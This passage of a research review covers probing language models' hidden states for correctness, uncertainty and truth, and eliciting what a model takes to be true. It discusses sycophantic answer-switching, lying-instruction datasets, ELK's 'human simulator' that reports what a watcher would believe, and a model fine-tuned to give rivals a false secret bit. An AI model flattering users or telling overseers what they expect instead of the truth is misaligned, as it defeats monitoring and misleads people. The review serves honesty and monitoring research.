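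Thirty of the model's 200 answers changed from right to wrong after the user's suggestion. For these, the self-judged probability fell by 0.85 on average, so the model usually gave the user's answer and then judged it false. When the user only asked the question again, the probe's score rose on answers that stayed wrong but self-judgement hardly changed, so the probe was not just a copy of self-judgement in this model.

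### Uncertainty and incorrectness features

A model can also be uncertain without giving a verdict, by spreading its probability over several answers. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this uncertainty from correctness inside Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using sparse autoencoders to split each hidden state into features.

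The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of the four options' probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

which is 1.39 if all four are equally likely and 0.17 if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. They called the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest "uncertain", and left out the rest. They then sorted the features into three groups:

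- **Uncertainty features** are more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers.
- **Incorrectness features** are more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right answers.
- **Mixed features** meet both conditions.

In Llama, the researchers found 700 uncertainty features, 255 incorrectness features and 102 mixed ones. To see what each feature does, they set it to zero, applied the corresponding change to the hidden state, and let the model continue.

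Suppressing incorrectness features had almost no effect on accuracy. Of the 137 tested individually in Llama, 68% left accuracy nearly unchanged, and the average change was −0.03 percentage points. Some uncertainty features in the last layers had large effects, and suppressing a single one lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. Suppressing 55 selected mixed features together raised accuracy on new questions from 61.9% to 63.0%, while suppressing random features made almost no difference.

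Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model, and that mixed features harm its answers. The second conclusion is doubtful because suppressing the mixed features mostly made the model more certain and only slightly more accurate. Average entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205. An entropy of 0.205 corresponds to a probability of about 0.96 for one option if the others are equally likely, yet the model was right only 63% of the time. The researchers had also chosen these 55 features because suppressing each one alone reduced entropy without reducing accuracy. When they chose features by entropy alone, suppressing them lowered accuracy by 10.8 points.

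The evidence for separate incorrectness features is also weak. The researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some may have qualified by chance. When they split the questions at the median entropy instead of using only the extremes, just 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features were still classified that way, and most of the others were reclassified as mixed. Incorrectness features also predicted correctness on new questions hardly better than chance, which would explain why suppressing them had no effect.

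Mixed features, which also tracked uncertainty, were much better predictors of errors. Three of them from one layer gave an AUROC of 0.787, close to the 0.805 from the entropy of the model's output, so the output probabilities contained at least as much information about errors as these features did. When the model answered only the 53% of questions that, based on these features, it was most likely to get right, its accuracy was 81%. Giving it "I don't know" as a fifth option raised its accuracy only to 64%.

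Research on larger parts of the network suggests that correctness and uncertainty are closely linked. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on eight models to predict how many of 32 answers to a question would be right. They then disabled one attention or feed-forward layer at a time and measured how much the model's accuracy and the probe's prediction changed. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, the two changes matched better than they would by chance. In a more precise experiment, they blanked out the subject of a question and restored hidden states from the original run one at a time. The states that restored the right answer were largely the ones that restored the probe's prediction.

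Teplica and colleagues conclude that the same parts of the network produce both the answer and the model's uncertainty about it. The answer and the uncertainty could still be separate features, because one layer can contain many. But the researchers measured uncertainty with a probe trained on the model's success rate, so their measure was bound to be related to correctness. Disabling the layers that recall a fact would affect both the answer and any prediction that depends on whether the model has recalled it.

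### Errors that look like knowledge

Some probes may detect whether the model has recalled something. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect the recall of stored knowledge, whether or not the resulting answer is true. For example, a model can use Barack Obama's strong association with Chicago to say correctly that he worked there, or incorrectly that he was born there. If it produces both answers by the same process, its hidden states may be similar.

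To test this, the researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. They divided the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the person's name. For each answer, they blocked information from the name from reaching the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". Otherwise they called it "unassociated", as when a model that knows nothing about a person makes up a plausible answer.

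Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table shows how well different methods separated each type of error from the correct answers.

| Method | AUROC for associated errors | AUROC for unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
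| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The probes detected unassociated errors easily but were much worse at detecting associated ones. Mistral's results were similar. Because 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, a probe tested on a representative sample of its answers could have a high AUROC while missing many of the associated errors.

Associated errors are also more common where people may be less likely to expect them. About 14% of Llama's answers about the people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages were associated errors, compared with 1% for the least viewed. The answer's probability did not help to find these errors, so the model was typically about as confident in them as in its correct answers. They could well be endorsed errors like those in Lu's group C, but Cheang and colleagues didn't ask the models to judge their answers.

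The conclusion that hidden states reflect recall instead of truth is a little too strong. An AUROC of 0.69 (interval 0.66 to 0.72) is well above chance, so the states contain some information that separates associated errors from correct answers. Part of this separation may come from how the researchers defined the groups. Every associated error depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and a probe could learn this difference without detecting truth.

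Recall is also a less obvious explanation for results in mathematics, where wrong answers often come from faulty calculations. Lu's self-judgement directions transferred between mathematics and film facts, which would be surprising if the directions detected only whether the model had recalled a fact about a person.

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse questions that it would otherwise get wrong, while still answering those it got right. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors, which was close to the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, its refusal rate for new questions that led to them rose to only 33%.

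## Correctness of an answer and truth of a statement

True and false statements are easier to collect than a model's own right and wrong answers. Researchers can generate thousands of them from a table of cities and countries. If a probe trained on such simple statements could also detect a model's mistakes, researchers could apply it to answers that are much harder to check. This would work if hidden states represent the truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer in the same way.

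Studies of this question use three kinds of text. In some, the model reads a finished statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." In others, researchers put a question in the prompt and insert a candidate answer where the model's reply would go. The rest use the model's own answers. Papers use "truthfulness" and "correctness" for all three, and much of their disagreement may come from comparing different kinds of text.

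### Three hypotheses

Let d_k be the average hidden state for right items minus the average for wrong ones in task k. A task might be reading statements about cities or answering addition problems. If there is one shared feature, every d_k points in the same direction. If there are two overlapping features, statements have one direction and the model's answers have another, but the two have a part in common. A third possibility is a general feature plus many task-specific ones:

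d_k = g + s_k

Here g is the same for all tasks and s_k belongs to task k alone.

| Hypothesis | Angle between directions | Transfer | Effect of removing a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | Close to zero | As good as training on the new task | Removing the direction found in one task leaves nothing to detect in any task |
| Two overlapping features | Intermediate between statements and answers | Above chance, but worse than training on the new kind of text | Removing the statement direction weakens probes for answers, but a new probe still works |
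| General and task-specific features | Varies from pair to pair | Varies from pair to pair | Removing g harms transfer everywhere, while removing s_k harms only task k |

With only two tasks, the last two hypotheses predict the same results, so researchers need several tasks to tell them apart.

A general feature can exist even when probes transfer poorly between two tasks. Suppose that d is (1, 3, 0) for one task and (1, 0, 3) for the other, and that each number varies randomly within each group with a standard deviation of 1. A difference-of-means probe trained on one task has an AUROC of 0.99 on that task but only 0.59 on the other, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.1. Yet the first number alone gives an AUROC of 0.76 on both tasks.

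Good results from a probe trained on both tasks do not prove that a general feature exists either. If d is (3, 0) for one task and (0, 3) for the other, the tasks share no signal. A probe with weights (1, 1) still reaches 0.93 on each, because it adds the two signals. A better test is to train the probe on many tasks and apply it to one left out of training.

### Why the angle between two directions can mislead

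Ordinary cosine similarity counts every number in the hidden state equally. But hidden states vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and a probe's weights have almost no effect where the states barely vary. Suppose the first number has a variance of 100, the second 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, which is close to the −1 of exact opposites, even though both scores depend almost entirely on the first number.

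Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states in the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √( (w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) (w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

In the example, this gives 0.998. Across pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Each hidden state in this model contains 8,192 numbers, but the data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions.

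The close fit is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probes trained on the test task were almost perfect, so their scores closely followed the labels, and any probe whose scores correlated with theirs had to follow the labels too. The measure describes transfer well, but it can't predict transfer to a task without labels, because it requires a probe trained on that task.

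The ordinary angle between two probes also can't explain why transfer may work in only one direction, because the angle is the same whichever probe is being tested. In their study of error correction, Kumaran and colleagues trained probes to predict the outcome of Gemma's check of its own answer. A probe trained on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, reached an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia questions, but the trivia probe reached only 0.587 on MNLI. The cosine between the two probes was 0.13 in both tests, whereas a weighted cosine can change with the test data.

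### Statements of increasing difficulty

Poulis and colleagues used only statements given to the model as input. Three of their six factual tasks covered the location of one city, a negated version ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") and two locations joined by "and". The other three required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of two to six cities. The three arithmetic tasks were equations with one, two or three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. False equations were off by 1 to 10.

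In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe for the truth of simple statements about location was almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to zero at layers 4 to 10, meaning that it almost always scored false statements above true ones. The probe may have detected whether the city and the country belong together, which makes an ordinary statement true and a negated one false. From the middle layers on, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds of statement. For statements that involved counting over five or six cities, truth became detectable only in much later layers, as it did for equations. Statements that involved counting over two cities behaved like simple facts, probably because the model could check each city without counting.

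A probe trained at layer 25 on equations with one operation transferred surprisingly well to facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks. This suggests that arithmetic and factual truth have something in common. But the same probe did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on equations with two operations also had an AUROC below 0.65 on those with three.

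These failures have more than one explanation. With one of the prompts, a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59 on new equations of the same kind. The model may not have worked out whether the equations were true, which would leave little signal for any probe to find. On counting over five cities, however, a probe trained on that task reached 0.82, while one trained on counting over two cities reached 0.57, so the hidden states contained a signal that the transferred probe missed.

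A model that writes its own solution can record intermediate results in the text, while a model reading an equation has to compute everything before the last token. The sharp drop in probe accuracy on multi-step equations therefore does not imply that correctness probes will fail on multi-step solutions.

Poulis and colleagues then put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the ones found without the question, although different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Adding the question also improved transfer to simple facts, where the probe for one operation reached 1.0 and the probe for two operations, which had transferred weakly before, reached 0.96. Transfer to the harder tasks did not improve in the same way. If a short question can change the direction this much, an experiment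 that compares bare statements with answers in a chat may be measuring the effect of the prompt.

Wording can affect transfer too. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines the statement-truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023 by training classifiers that use only the words of each statement. A word classifier and probes on two Llama 2 models were trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested on Spanish-English translations. The classifier was right 49% of the time and the probes 97% of the time, so those probes clearly used more than wording.

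But when the training data contained only "larger than" statements and the test data only "smaller than" ones, the word classifier got every case wrong. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time, so it seems to have relied on much the same cue. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe was right 55% of the time.

False statements may also sound less plausible than true ones. In the logic experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a probe on Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.962 when the model had read the premises and the conclusion, and 0.817 when it had read only the conclusion. Much of the signal therefore did not depend on the reasoning. The probe did need the premises when the false conclusions were made by swapping the roles in a true one, and without them its AUROC fell from 0.915 to 0.592.

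### General and domain-specific directions

Ying and colleagues tested the general-plus-specific hypothesis with supplied statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four. They also transferred to some existing tests in which a model lies in its own responses, but scored only about 0.55 on two new kinds of lying.

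In the first dataset, the model had changed its answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with the user. These were the model's own answers, but the labels recorded whether it had abandoned its original answer, not whether the new one was correct. The second dataset gave the model an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, followed by supplied statements. A true statement counted as a lie because it went against the instruction, so a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 rather than near 1. The low scores show that these probes do not detect lying in general, but they provide little evidence about whether truth and correctness share a feature.

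A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general direction, though they acknowledge that adding separate signals together could produce the same result. The transfer from definitions to ethics is better evidence, because that probe's training data included no ethical statements.

The researchers used two methods to look for more specific directions. The first repeatedly trains a probe on all domains, removes its direction from the hidden states and trains another on what remains. They removed five general directions this way, then nine more that only some of the domains shared. After these removals, probes trained on one domain were still accurate on that domain but close to chance on the others. Part of this result follows from the procedure, which removes what the domains share before looking for what is specific to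 each.

The second method, LEACE, removes everything that a linear probe could use to tell true from false statements in one domain. Probes then trained on the other domains still classified those domains' statements perfectly. If truth were a single shared feature, removing it from one domain would have removed it from all of them, so this result is strong evidence against a shared feature, unless the remaining signals came from the wording. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements for four of the five domains, and its false statements could have telltale wording that differs between domains.

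The researchers also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along these directions and measured the probability of right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised the ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer probability by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small, but the general direction may be useful for monitoring a model even if it does not help produce the model's answers.

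### Supplied answers to questions

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used supplied answers to multiple-choice questions. Over 50 questions, they averaged the difference between the hidden state for the right answer and the mean hidden state for the wrong ones. For each new question, they chose the option whose hidden state lay furthest along this average direction. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the cosines between directions from three benchmarks were no higher than 0.31, and mostly below 0.17. They did not use the weighted cosine, so the low values alone do not establish that the features are separate.

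The direction computed from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, transferred well to history and biology, where it was 5 to 22 percentage points more accurate than choosing by token probability. Results on two other benchmarks were much worse. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing by token probability. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the sentence that best continues a text. In the table, "own" means a direction computed from the same benchmark.

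| Model | HellaSwag, science direction | HellaSwag, own direction | TruthfulQA, science direction | TruthfulQA, own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −11.0 | +6.3 | +4.8 | +41.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −16.7 | −4.7 | +12.9 | +38.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −26.7 | −16.4 | +8.6 | +44.9 |

The negative numbers mean that the science direction did worse than token probability on HellaSwag. They don't show that it pointed the wrong way, so they are not evidence that the signal for a plausible continuation is slightly opposed to the one for factual correctness, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest it may be. For two of the three models, even HellaSwag's own direction did worse than token probability, so the method itself works poorly on this benchmark. The science direction scored 10 to 17 points below HellaSwag's own, so it did transfer poorly, but that can happen without the two signals being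 opposed.

Cho and colleagues also used supplied answers. Probes trained on one of their five question-answering datasets had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the others. Training on several datasets together raised the range to 0.73 to 0.91. Probes can transfer as poorly on supplied answers as on a model's own, so the difference between reading and producing text can't explain every failure.

### Conflicting results on the model's own answers

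Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on models' own answers to questions from seven datasets. Most of their results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at the token that ends the answer. The probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions but not between these and biology or mathematics. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their probes, trained on simple statements, also worked on logical combinations of statements, supplied answers to MMLU exam questions and a model's own answers to trivia questions.

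The two papers use different standards for successful transfer. Bao and colleagues required only an AUROC above 0.5 across negation and logical combinations, while Azizian and colleagues compared each transferred probe with one trained on the target task. An AUROC of 0.65 would meet the first standard but probably not the second. The tasks also differ. Trivia questions ask about facts similar to those in simple statements, and Azizian and colleagues also found good transfer among general-knowledge questions.

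Azizian and colleagues describe the directions as orthogonal, but they use the word for most cosines below 0.5. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.4 would suggest considerable overlap. They also trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, and found that probes for different tasks used almost entirely different dimensions. This is weak evidence of separate features, because probes that use different dimensions can still detect the same thing.

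The test with mixed training data is more convincing. A probe trained on six datasets did clearly worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset, and so did the best combination of the other six directions. More complex probes did not help. One method for setting cautious cut-offs kept false positives on the unseen task to 9% on average but recognised only 24% of the right answers. These results rule out a single shared feature that works equally well everywhere, at least at the layers and tokens tested. They are still consistent with a weaker general feature alongside task-specific ones.

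Azizian and colleagues also found that a single probe trained on all seven datasets worked about as well as one made by adding the weights of the seven separate probes. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. But directions that partly agree reinforce one another when added, so this result does not distinguish between the hypotheses.

A probe trained on a model's own answers may predict correctness from signs that a question is difficult. These signs may differ between subjects, so a probe that relies on them in biology may fail on arithmetic. Poor transfer between correctness probes could therefore reflect different signs of difficulty, even if the hidden states represent correctness in the same way across tasks. Statement datasets largely avoid this problem because they contain true and false versions of similar statements.

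The trivia experiment by Bao and colleagues comes closest to testing directly whether a statement-truth probe detects a model's own mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question 20 times, and 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, of which 64.1% were right. It therefore accepted about 93% of the right answers but rejected only 35% of the wrong ones. Since the experiment combined answers to all the questions, the probe could have achieved this partly by detecting which questions were unfamiliar to the model.

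Choosing among answers to the same question avoids that problem. Armstrong and colleagues used their science direction to choose among five model-generated answers to each question in the same trivia dataset. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's single most likely answer and 46.7% if the best answer was always chosen. They attribute this to a difference in format, since the supplied science answers were short and the generated ones were often long. Length alone could explain the failure, so the experiment doesn't show that the underlying features differ.

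Whether a probe transfers also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B and worked for all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they read only one layer in each model. Poulis and colleagues found that the same probe can fail on negation in an early layer and succeed in a later one, so some of the failures in weaker models may come from probing too early a layer.

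*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much more accurate a correctness probe was than always guessing the more common label. A Llama model's probe kept 81% of this advantage on new datasets, while Gemma and Qwen probes did worse on average than guessing. The researchers measured accuracy without refitting the probes, so a poorly placed cut-off could explain some of these losses even if the probes ranked the answers well.

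### How reading and producing an answer may differ

Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe on statements written from templates and also applied it to 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had generated. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got similar results. On the template statements, average accuracy was highest at layer 20, at 71%, compared with 64% at the last layer. But on the generated sentences, the last layer did better than layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.72.

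Servedio and colleagues point out that many of the false statements were absurd, such as one about zebras flying. A model would rarely write such sentences, so a probe trained on them may not learn to recognise realistic errors. They created false statements to which the model assigned high probability, and also collected the model's own answers to questions. They found that it was still difficult to get probes to transfer to the model's own output.

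Research on how models detect errors offers another reason for a difference. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traced which parts of four small models led them to call short solutions to addition problems valid or invalid. The models relied on attention heads in lower and middle layers that compare the numbers in the solution. These heads can detect that "5 + 8 = 13" does not match "Jane has 16 apples". The models computed the sum mostly in higher layers, after this check. Adding information from the higher layers back into lower ones made the models much better at detecting errors.

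A model that miscalculates 5 + 8 as 16 may then write that Jane has 16 apples. A consistency check would not detect this error because the two numbers match. A probe trained on planted errors could therefore miss the model's own mistakes if it learned to detect mismatches between numbers. The experiment used small sums and traced the models' verdicts rather than training correctness probes, so it suggests where signals of consistency and correctness might differ but doesn't show that they do.

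### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would use the same equations as statements and as answers. But simply typing an answer that the model has already produced after the same prompt would change nothing, because the same text gives the same hidden states. Any difference between reading and producing must come from something else, such as the surrounding text or the kinds of mistakes in it. The experiment should vary these two separately:

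| | The model's own mistakes | Mistakes planted by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| **In the model's reply** | Own answers | Supplied answers |
| **As a statement in the prompt** | Own mistakes read back as statements | Ordinary false statements |

Researchers could have a model answer each three-digit sum several times and keep the sums it got right at least once and wrong at least once. They would then put the right answer, the model's wrong answer and a planted wrong answer to each sum into both formats. The two formats and two kinds of wrong answer make four conditions, and a probe trained in one could be tested in the other three, on sums not used for training. If a probe trained on ordinary statements fails on the model's own answers, its results in the other two conditions would show whether the format or the type of mistake is responsible.

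The planted mistakes should be as likely under the model as its own mistakes. Otherwise, a probe could succeed by detecting surprising digits. The researchers would have to test every layer, with and without a request to judge correctness, and compare bare equations separately from those that follow written reasoning. To test for a shared feature, they could remove the direction found in statements and train a new probe on the model's answers. If the new probe still worked, the truth of statements and the correctness of answers could not depend on a single linear feature. Adding factual questions would help distinguish two overlapping features from a general feature with additional task-specific features.

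The experiment also needs cases where the model rejects a right answer and cases where it endorses a wrong one, because a statement-truth probe could transfer well to the model's answers just by detecting what the model would endorse. If the shared feature is correctness, the probe should score the rejected right answers above the endorsed wrong ones in both formats.

No published study appears to have done this. Bao and colleagues tested transfer from statements to a model's own answers, but they used different questions and did not test the reverse. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* includes both supplied and generated conclusions to logic problems but does not report how well a probe trained on one works on the other. Lu tested directions from a model's own answers on supplied answers and included conflict cases. The part that transferred followed the model's self-judgement.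 But the supplied answers were to different questions, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of who produced the answer.

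## Using correctness probes to find out what a model takes to be true

None of the probes so far recognises truth in every kind of text, but correctness labels could still help with truth elicitation in a more limited way. Researchers could first search without labels for features that behave like truth, then use program-checked answers to decide which feature to trust.

### Finding candidates without labels

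This plan builds on a proposal that Collin Burns made in 2022, based on the label-free probe of Burns and colleagues. The probe reads two copies of a yes-or-no question, one answered "Yes" and the other "No", and gives them probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true. Training minimises

loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. Many features other than truth can make this loss small. One example is a feature that represents what most people believe, because people who accept a statement usually reject its negation.

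Burns expected a very capable model to represent only a few of these truth-like features, such as its own view of a statement and what a person would say about it. If researchers could list them all, they would need very little information to pick the right one, since ten bits are enough to choose among even 1,024 candidates.

Burns hoped to get even these bits without labels, though correctness labels are a more direct source. A feature for human opinion should stay near 0.5 on questions nobody can answer, while a feature for the model's own view should be closer to 0 or 1.

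*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shows that finding a truth direction may require very little labelling. For each pair of one true and one false statement, it subtracts one statement's hidden state from the other's to get a difference d. It then finds the direction along which these differences are largest, which depends only on the sum of d·dᵀ over all pairs. Swapping the two statements turns d into −d and leaves this sum unchanged, so finding the direction doesn't require knowing which statement in each pair is true. Labels are needed only to decide which end of the direction means "true", which takes one bit, and to test the result. But someone must still know that exactly one statement in each pair is true.

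Fabien Roger questioned whether a few bits would be enough. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), he ran the method of Burns and colleagues 20 times on the same models, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 runs. On UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, accuracy was 92% for the first direction and 91% for the second. Combinations of these directions often worked too, so Roger estimated that choosing one would take at least 20 bits.

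Burns replied that the 20 probes might classify statements as true or false in nearly the same way, in which case they would count as one feature. Another of Roger's results supports this. When he removed the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements, new probes did no better than chance. For truth elicitation, the number of directions therefore matters less than whether probes along them ever classify the same statement differently.

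### Labels for problems people cannot solve

People can check the answers to some problems without knowing them beforehand. Few people could quickly find the two prime factors of 8,633, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm them. When a number has many hundreds of digits, nobody may be able to find its factors, but a computer can instantly check a proposed pair. Similarly, a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof that no person could have written.

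These problems help distinguish a feature that tracks the model's view from one that tracks human opinion. On easy questions, people and the model mostly agree, so either feature would predict the labels. But people have no opinion about whether a proposed factorization of a huge number is right until someone checks it, so a feature that tracks human opinion should do no better than chance on these problems.

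However, most problems with such checkers come from mathematics, programming and logic. People would most want to elicit a model's view on questions without a checker, such as whether a plan has a hidden danger. The proposal therefore depends on an inference from one kind of question to another, which needs four premises:

1. The labels are sound, so an answer that passes the check is correct.
2. One of the candidates represents what the model takes to be true, and it predicts the labels.
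3. Every rival candidate fails on some of the checked answers.
4. The candidate that does best on checked answers also works on claims that nobody can check.

### Mistakes that the model can and cannot recognise

A correctness label records whether an answer is right, not whether the model takes it to be right. An elicitation method can recover knowledge behind a wrong answer only if the model represents that answer as wrong. In the experiments on three-digit addition, a probe could recover the right digit when Gemma was about to write a wrong one, and an elicitation method could use that information. But a model that has learned a false date of birth may represent that date as true. A probe might still flag the answer because the person is obscure, in which case it would be detecting a question the model is likely to get wrong rather than knowledge the model failed to express.

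The probe that predicts correctness most accurately may not be the best guide to what the model takes to be true. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. It represents 60 of the wrong answers as wrong and takes the other 140 answers to be right. A perfect probe for what the model takes to be true would classify 160 of the 200 answers correctly. A rival that also uses signs of difficulty might classify 170 correctly, by catching 75 of the wrong answers and rejecting only five right ones. Choosing by accuracy would favour the rival, even though it is a worse guide to the model's view.

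A within-question comparison prevents a candidate from winning this way, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the model can recognise. Mistakes that the model repeats on almost every attempt are the hardest for probes to detect, and they may leave little sign in its hidden states.

### Choosing between two candidates

An answer's label helps researchers choose between two candidates only if the candidates disagree about that answer, because then exactly one of them is right. Researchers can therefore run both candidates on many unlabelled answers and label only those where they disagree. If the candidates disagree on 5% of answers, 300 unlabelled answers will yield about 15 worth labelling.

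The table gives the chance that researchers pick the worse candidate if they label an odd number of disagreements and choose the candidate that is right on more of them.

| Share of disagreements on which the better candidate is right | 1 label | 5 labels | 15 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |

If the better candidate is right 80% of the time, there is only a 0.4% chance that at least eight of 15 labels will favour the worse candidate and lead to the wrong choice. Random labelling errors do limited damage. If one label in ten is wrong, the better candidate appears right 74% of the time, and the chance of a wrong choice rises to about 2%.

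*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) develops a general version of this procedure for ordinary classifiers. Its running example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could fit this training data perfectly by recognising either the animal or the background. The method trains several classifiers that fit the labelled data but make different predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert can then show which classifier recognises animals.

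In one experiment, every waterbird in the training data appeared on water and every landbird on land. The new data also included waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Ordinary training produced a classifier with 7% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. Lee and colleagues trained two classifiers and used 16 labels from the new data to choose between them. The chosen classifier reached 82% on its worst combination.

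They also give a bound on the number of labels needed to choose the best of N candidates with an error probability of at most δ:

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference in error rate between the best candidate and the second best. If the better of two candidates is right on 80% of the disagreements, Δ is 0.6 on those items, and the bound is 34 labels for an error probability of 1%. The bound is cautious, since an exact calculation shows that 15 labels are enough. With a million candidates, or about 20 bits, the bound rises only to 107 labels if Δ stays the same, so Roger's 20 bits would not make the choice impractical. A small Δ would be a bigger problem, because a gap one tenth as large requires 100 times as many labels.

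The formula assumes that the labels are a random sample of the data the chosen classifier will be used on. The bird experiment came close to this by taking its 16 labels from the new data. Researchers have no such labels for claims that nobody can check, so the bound does not apply to those claims.

Suppose, as a toy example, that the first number in a hidden state is 1 for true mathematical statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for everything else, and that the second number does the same for medicine. The direction (1, 1) classifies statements in both subjects correctly, while (1, −1) gets every mathematical statement right and every medical statement wrong. Both directions give opposite scores to a statement and its negation, so the label-free method provides no basis for choosing between them. Both also fit any number of labels from mathematics, but a single label from medicine would settle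 the choice. The small number of labels in the table is therefore no evidence that a direction chosen in one subject will work in another.

### Rivals that fit every label

A probe might track something other than what the model takes to be true and still fit the labels from every subject that people can check. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with an example in which a camera watches a diamond. One AI predicts what the camera will record, and a second, called the reporter, uses the first one's internal state to answer questions about the diamond. A "direct translator" reports what the predicting AI represents as having happened, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. The two give the same answers when people can tell what happened. But if a thief replaces the footage with a picture of the untouched diamond,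 the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is still there.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for solving this problem and looked for ways each could fail. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers differ between two situations with identical footage, since a simulator would give the same answers in both. But a simulator could use the internal state to pick at random among the events that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then differ without reporting what happened. The Center was looking for methods that work even in the worst case, so its counterexamples show what could happen rather than what current models do.

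*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a small language-model experiment in which truth is not the only property that fits all of a probe's training labels. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who introduces themselves as an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to give allies the true bit and rivals the opposite one. With allies, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those conversations cannot distinguish them. With rivals they are always opposite, so a probe that scores *a* as a detector of the truth must score 1 − *a* as a detector of the prescribed answer.

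At the model's last layer, the probe fitted to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. In effect, it detected the prescribed answer. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so they still contained information about the true bit. This second probe had about twice as much training data, which may account for some of its advantage.

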